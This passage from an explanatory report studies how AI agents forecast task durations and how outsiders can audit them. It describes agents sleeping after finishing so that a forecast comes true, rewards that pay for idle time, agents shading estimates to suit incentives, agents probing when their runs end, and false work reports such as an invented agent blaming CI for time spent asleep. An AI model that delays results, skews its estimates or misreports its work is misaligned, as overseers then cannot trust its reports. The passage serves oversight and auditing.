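In 158 runs with transcripts clear enough to classify how Astra used the time, it slept in 14 after appearing to finish and rechecked earlier work in 74. All 14 were among the 49 on-time runs on practical tasks rather than exam questions. Rechecking can be useful, but Astra scored higher when asked to spend the longest time than when asked to spend the shortest on only 23% of tasks.

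None of this is evidence of deceit, because the researchers had asked the agents to fill the time and nobody rewarded them for making a forecast come true. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko state that sleeping here doesn't show that an agent was evading oversight. The experiment shows that agents can fill time, but not that they would do so to protect a forecast.

Training can strengthen this control. In *Timely Machine*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to solve problems within a given time, using a tool that reports how much time has passed. They began with supervised examples and then used reinforcement learning, during which they multiplied the reported generation time by different factors to imitate faster and slower machines.

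In the test, the model had three quarters of the time that each problem would normally take. The share of problems it finished on time rose from 30% to 53% on AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 48% to 56% on an easier mathematics benchmark. Training on the supervised examples alone raised the shares to 47% and 56%, so it accounted for most of the improvement. If the AIME test had the usual 30 questions, reinforcement learning increased the number finished on time by only two.

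The model didn't have to forecast anything, because the prompt set the time limit. But the reward shows how training could encourage an agent to fill time. A run that exceeded the limit earned nothing. A correct answer within the limit earned a bonus proportional to

$$U(t)=\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{t}{T_{\max}}\right)$$

where *t* is the time used and *T*<sub>max</sub> is the limit. With a limit of 15 minutes, *U* is 0.87 for a correct answer after 10 minutes and 1 for the same answer after 15. Ma and colleagues wanted the model to use spare time for better reasoning, but the formula pays the same for idle time. There is no sign that their model learned to idle, and in one published example it answered after 1.4 of the 5.3 seconds allowed. An agent with a sleep command and the same reward would have a reason to use it.

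### Removing the reward for delay

The most direct remedy is to score an agent's forecast against a separate run in which the agent doesn't know the forecast, as AgentTime does. The agent then can't improve its score by delaying the result. Lin and colleagues get the same advantage by using recorded games.

Separate runs are expensive, however. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko put the cost of model access for their 666 unrestricted runs at about $10,000, or $15 each, and reinforcement learning could need many thousands of runs. A single run is also a noisy sample of how long a task takes. If the same model both forecasts and does the work, training could still teach it habits that make its forecasts come true, such as always taking 15 minutes over a bug fix. Using a fixed copy of the agent for the runs prevents that, but the forecasts will go out of date when the working agent changes. The method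 also fails for approvals, because a colleague won't review the same change twice as if it were new.

Another remedy is to charge the agent for the time it uses. Suppose that the agent loses one point per minute of forecast error and *k* points per minute of runtime. After finishing early, each minute of sleep saves one point and costs *k*, so sleeping pays only if *k* is below 1. In the example with 10 minutes of work and a 15-minute forecast, the losses are:

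| Charge per minute | Deliver after 10 minutes | Sleep until 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1.5 | 20 | 22.5 |

A smaller charge is enough for a 90% forecast. The quantile loss for finishing early is 0.1 per minute, so with any charge above 0.1, sleeping worsens the agent's score. If the agent gives both a 50% and a 90% forecast and the score adds the two losses, the charge has to exceed 0.6.

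Penalizing an agent for the time it takes also rewards rushing. The agent could skip tests or submit a fix it hasn't checked, so the reward for quality must be large enough to outweigh the gain from finishing sooner. The penalty also shouldn't cover time spent waiting for permission, because the agent would then gain by avoiding actions that need approval or by pressing people to answer quickly.

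Training could instead score only waits that the agent can't influence, such as the delay before a shared machine starts a job the agent has already submitted. In the terms of *Performative Prediction*, the forecast then hardly affects the outcome. Companies also have plenty of suitable data, since old queue records show both what was known at submission and how long the job waited. The agent could practise on thousands of past waits without submitting a job.

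An agent has some influence over most waits. It can choose when to submit a job, how large a job to request and whether to cancel it, so scoring should start only after those choices. In live scoring, a forecast can also change the wait it predicts. If the agent warns that approval will probably take until tomorrow, the user may message the colleague and get an answer in ten minutes. Penalising that forecast would discourage useful warnings. Scoring only waits also leaves out working time, and the poor transfer between tasks in BAGEN suggests that practice on queues may not improve other forecasts.

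The last option is to have a different model make the forecast. A forecaster that can't decide when the work ends can't improve its score by sleeping until the predicted time. Damani and colleagues' results suggest that little calibration would be lost. They trained a separate model to judge the answers of a conventionally trained one. Its average calibration gap on HotpotQA was 7 percentage points, compared with 3 for the model that judged its own answers. On the six other sets of questions, the gap was 24 points for the separate model and 21 for the model that judged its own answers.

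A separate forecaster costs more to run and may know less about what the agent plans to do. If the working agent sees the forecast, for example because the user passes on the expected finishing time, it can still make the forecast come true. Hiding the forecast would help, but a manager agent may need it to plan other work. Developers should avoid rewarding the working agent for the forecaster's accuracy, because that would give it a reason to sleep until the predicted finishing time.

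These remedies work best together. A developer could train a separate forecaster on recorded runs and queue logs, score its forecasts with a bounded proper scoring rule, and reward the working agent only for good results delivered promptly. No available study tests this combination. Before building it, a developer should check whether the trained forecaster beats the median time of similar past tasks. Using the median requires no training and gives the agent no reason to delay.

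## How can an outsider check an agent's claims about time?

An outsider can check most of an agent's claims about time against records that the agent can't edit. A single log may disprove a claim about how long the agent worked or what delayed it. Checking calibration requires dozens of forecasts. Testing whether an agent changes its estimates to suit itself requires an experiment. Researchers have run such experiments on other quantities, but apparently not on durations.

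### Three faults

| Fault | Example | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor calibration | The agent's 90% times hold for only 70% of tasks | Many stored forecasts and their outcomes |
| Shading: the agent's estimate differs from what its own evidence supports | Similar tasks took an hour, but the agent tells the user three | What the agent knew at the time, and its estimate when nothing depends on the answer |
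| A false account of time spent or the cause of a delay | The agent blames CI for time it spent asleep | Timestamps from the harness and the CI service |

These faults can occur separately, since an agent can be badly calibrated even when it honestly reports what it expects, and one that deliberately skews an estimate may turn out to be right.

An agent can give a false account of time without meaning to deceive anyone. *Why can't agents tell the time?*, a software developer's blog post (PHP Boy Scout, 2026), describes an agent that had 90 minutes for a task and, after about four minutes, reported that it had used about 50. The developer suspects that the agent had added up its own estimates for each step without checking a clock. In another session, the agent wrote down its start time at the beginning and later reported the elapsed time correctly. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that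 agents are usually accurate when their transcripts contain time cues, so a large error is more suspicious if the agent had clock readings to work from.

Agents often make false claims about their work in general. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real coding sessions against the records of the work. They found that 37% of the reports contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that the records contradicted or that went further than the records could support.

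An auditor should distinguish unsupported claims from false ones. If an agent blames a slow database for a delay and the log shows only that the tests were slow, the explanation is unsupported but could still be true. Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. In 25 of these, the agent had presented an unproven cause as established. Another 11 involved wrong quantities, though they didn't count errors about time separately.

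### What to record

A useful audit record contains:

- The forecast, stored before work starts, with its probabilities and a definition of "finished". Tests passing and a colleague approving the change are different events.
- The information the agent had when it made the forecast, such as the queue length and past waits.
- The total time from a timer that the agent can't reach.
- The time of every submission, start, finish and approval, with the version of the code involved.
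- The time when the result was ready and the time when the agent delivered it.

To prove later that nobody changed a forecast, the harness can send the user a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the text. An auditor also needs the stored information about the queue to tell a deliberately skewed forecast from an honest mistake.

The timer in AgentTime runs outside the agent's container, where the agent can't see or change the recorded time. It is monotonic, so it keeps counting even if someone resets the machine's clock. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also cite an investigation into agents (believed to come from internal OpenAI runs) that used an external "heartbeat" to probe when their runs would end. Such probing is a good reason to keep the timer out of an agent's reach.

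The version matters because a timestamp can be correct and still belong to the wrong event. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had tested an older version. In another, the agent claimed that a fix was already in an accepted change. Two timestamps are enough to disprove this, because the project had accepted the change more than an hour before the fix existed.

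Clocks on different machines may disagree by seconds or minutes, so auditors should calculate each duration from two readings of the same clock where they can. They should also expect gaps in the records. Yang and colleagues couldn't classify 56 further disputed claims because the records didn't show the state of the work.

### Testing "blocked on CI for two hours"

Suppose that an agent delivers a fix at 12:24 and explains that it was blocked on CI for two hours. The harness and the CI service recorded these events (the example is invented):

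| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | User hands over the task; agent forecasts a 50% chance of finishing by 11:15 and 90% by 13:00 | Harness |
| 10:18 | Agent submits version 1 and starts on the documentation | CI and harness |
| 10:33 | Agent finishes the documentation and sleeps for 74 minutes | Harness |
| 10:43 | CI starts testing version 1 | CI |
| 11:02 | Version 1 fails | CI |
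| 11:47 | Agent wakes and reads the result | Harness |
| 11:58 | Agent submits version 2 and waits | CI and harness |
| 12:04 | CI starts testing version 2 | CI |
| 12:22 | Version 2 passes | CI |
| 12:24 | Agent delivers the fix | Harness |

The first submission and the final pass are 124 minutes apart, which is probably where the two hours come from. A CI job was waiting or running for only 68 of those minutes, and the agent spent 15 of the 68 writing documentation, so it was blocked on CI for 53 minutes. In the rest of the 124 minutes, the agent spent 11 minutes fixing the code and slept for 45 minutes even though the result was ready.

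The sleep command shows that the claim is false and that the largest avoidable delay was the agent's choice of when to check. If the log had only a gap between 10:33 and 11:47, the auditor couldn't conclude that the agent was idle. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko point out that a gap in visible output doesn't prove that reasoning paused. The auditor also can't tell from the log whether the agent was hiding its long sleep or had subtracted the wrong timestamps.

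The forecast was reasonably good. The agent missed its 50% time but met its 90% time, as a calibrated forecaster often would.

A program can do this arithmetic for every task. A language model can help check claims about causes, which need more interpretation. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and records and asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It found 60% of them. When it was also given a procedure based on the researchers' categories, it found 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

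### How many forecasts an audit needs

Suppose that an agent gives 80% ranges that contain only 60% of outcomes. In 20 forecasts, it will miss eight times on average, while a calibrated agent will miss four. Luck can easily blur that difference, so the auditor needs a threshold that a calibrated agent would rarely reach. If forecasts are independent, the chance that a calibrated agent misses at least *k* of *n* is

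$$P(M\ge k)=\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\,0.2^{\,i}\,0.8^{\,n-i}$$

The table uses the lowest threshold that keeps this chance below 5%. The last two columns give the chance that an overconfident agent reaches the threshold.

| Forecasts | Misses needed | False alarm | Caught if coverage is 60% | Caught if coverage is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 3% | 37% | 15% |
| 20 | 8 | 3% | 58% | 23% |
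| 50 | 16 | 3% | 90% | 43% |
| 100 | 28 | 3% | over 99% | 70% |

The miscalibrated agent has a 42% chance of passing with 20 forecasts and a 10% chance with 50, so a pass on 20 is weak evidence of calibration. A smaller fault, such as 70% coverage, can go undetected even with 100 forecasts. An agent could also pass by giving enormous ranges, so the auditor should score the same forecasts with a proper scoring rule.

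These figures assume that each forecast is independent evidence. Suppose one outage makes eight of an agent's 50 tasks late, and the agent also misses eight of the other 42. The total of 16 misses reaches the threshold, although the agent's record on the unaffected tasks is as expected. If the auditor counts the outage as a single miss, the agent missed nine of 43, or 21%.

The auditor shouldn't simply delete the outage, because 80% ranges ought to allow for outages. But a single outage is little evidence of how often they happen. Conversely, a quiet month can make an overconfident agent look calibrated.

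A standard formula gives a rough effective sample size when tasks come in groups:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

Here *m* is the number of tasks in each group and *r* is the correlation between misses in the same group. If an agent makes five forecasts a day for ten days and *r* is 0.5, the 50 forecasts give about as much information as 17 independent ones.

### Does the estimate change with who benefits?

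To test for shading, an auditor can give an agent the same task and the same queue records in several fresh sessions. Each time, the auditor asks by when the agent has a 50% chance of finishing. Only the consequence changes:

| Version | What the agent learns |
|---|---|
| Neutral | The estimate is for the records only |
| A long answer pays | The agent earns a bonus if it finishes within its estimate |
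| A short answer pays | The user will give the task to the agent with the shortest estimate |

If the typical answers are 60, 90 and 45 minutes, the agent's estimate doubles from 45 to 90 minutes when the incentive switches from short to long. Comparing each task with itself removes differences between tasks. With 30 tasks, the auditor could measure the typical ratio to within about 15% if the log of the ratio has a standard deviation of 0.4 across tasks.

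The question has to specify the 50% time, because an agent that hears about a strict deadline might reasonably switch to a more cautious quantile. The auditor should also vary the evidence, for example by raising the number of jobs ahead from three to 12. An honest estimate should rise with the queue and stay the same when only the bonus changes. *Resist and Update* (2026) describes a way to pursue a similar goal inside the model, by moving its reports towards those it would give without the incentive while keeping them responsive to legitimate evidence.

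Language models slightly distort other numbers when a prompt gives them a reason to. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) showed eight models a number between 0 and 1 and asked them to report it to someone who would act on it. In the prompt, they told each model that it preferred an action slightly above the true value. The models mostly added that difference to the number they reported. When the difference was 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of the true value plus 0.01. Whether the prompt emphasised honesty or the model's own payoff made almost no difference to the reports.

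Asking a neutral question helps show whether an agent is shading its answer or doesn't know it. *Read, Then Shade?* (Hasani Balyani, 2026) tested four small vision models on reporting the position of a red circle on a scale, sometimes with a simulated payment for an answer three units to one side. Qwen2.5-VL 3B evidently could read the images, because it got all 120 right when asked neutrally, but it gave exactly the paid answer for 87 of them when a payment was on offer. Gemma 3 4B read only 75 correctly when asked neutrally, so its wrong answers under payment are harder to interpret.

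Averages can hide this behaviour. In a pilot for the same study, the average shift was 3.0 units when the model received the position as text and 2.7 when it read it from an image. But the model gave the exact paid answer in all 100 text cases and in only 68 of the image cases. An auditor of time estimates should therefore check individual answers as well as the mean.

These experiments don't establish a motive, because a model may treat a stated payment as an instruction. Hasani Balyani makes no claim about intent. But three of the four models skewed every text report even after learning that the client wanted the true value.

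No published test of this kind appears to use durations. The scoring guide in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) comes close because it counts invented deadlines, approval steps and system limitations as false claims. But agents can also make false claims without an incentive to lie, so an agent that passes the incentive test could still misreport how long it worked. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) studies agents under no pressure to lie, and cites an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 23% of the misalignment episodes.

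### When vague estimates pay

Call centres have long had reasons to misstate their waiting times. In *We Will Be Right with You*, Allon, Bassamboo and Gurvich (2011) modelled a firm that chooses what to announce and callers who decide whether to believe it but can't verify it. The firm wants more callers to stay than would if they knew the true wait, but neither side gains from a very long wait.

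A simplified example shows how a vague announcement can work. Suppose a wait is equally likely to be any length up to 60 minutes. Callers want to stay if the wait is under 20 minutes, and the firm wants them to stay if it is under 30.

| Announcement | Callers who stay | Average benefit per caller, in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 |
| "Short" below 30 minutes, otherwise "long" | 50% | 2.5 |
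| The exact wait | 33% | 3.3 |

Callers who stay gain 20 minutes minus their wait, and those who hang up gain nothing. Without an announcement, callers expect to wait 30 minutes, so they hang up. If they hear "short", they expect to wait 15 minutes and stay, although some will wait more than 20 and regret it. With this vague announcement, the firm keeps half of all callers, instead of the third who would stay if told their exact wait. Callers are still better off on average than with no information.

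This stops working if the two sides' interests are too far apart. If the firm wanted callers to stay for any wait under 50 minutes, "short" would mean an average of 25 minutes, and sceptical callers would hang up. The full model, which also accounts for how these decisions change the queue, likewise has outcomes in which a simple "high congestion" or "low congestion" message helps both sides.

Callers can learn from a distorted message as long as the distortion is consistent. Kellogg Insight's *We Will Be Right with You* (2010), an article about the research, describes a firm that told callers in the first ten places that they were first in line, and those in the next ten that they were second. A regular caller could work out how long "first" usually takes. In the same way, a user can correct an agent that always adds 50% to its estimates, but not one that adds 50% only when a bonus depends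 on it, unless the user knows about the bonus.

*The Impact of Delaying the Delay Announcements* shows that a firm can gain credibility by waiting before it announces a delay, but that in other settings waiting makes the outcome worse.

Unlike the callers in these models, users of agents can compare stored forecasts with what happened. A vague "soon" makes that comparison difficult, so agents should give times and probabilities even when the range is wide.

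### Safety margins that users can see

A safety margin is sensible when finishing late would be much worse for the user than finishing early, but the agent misleads the user if it presents the padded time as the time it expects to finish. It can avoid this by giving both times and the reason for the difference, for example: "I have a 50% chance of finishing by 14:00 and a 90% chance of finishing by 16:00, because some test runs take two hours longer. For the customer meeting, I'd plan on 16:00."

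Hidden margins also multiply when agents manage other agents. If three agents in a chain each add 50% to the estimate they receive, a one-hour estimate becomes almost three and a half hours. If they pass on the original estimate and its uncertainty instead, the user can apply one margin at the end.

Separate timestamps for "ready" and "delivered" will show whether an agent holds back a finished result until its margin runs out. The record can also show that the margin is too large. A calibrated agent would meet all of 50 independent 90% forecasts only about 0.5% of the time, so an agent that meets all 50 is almost certainly adding too much time.
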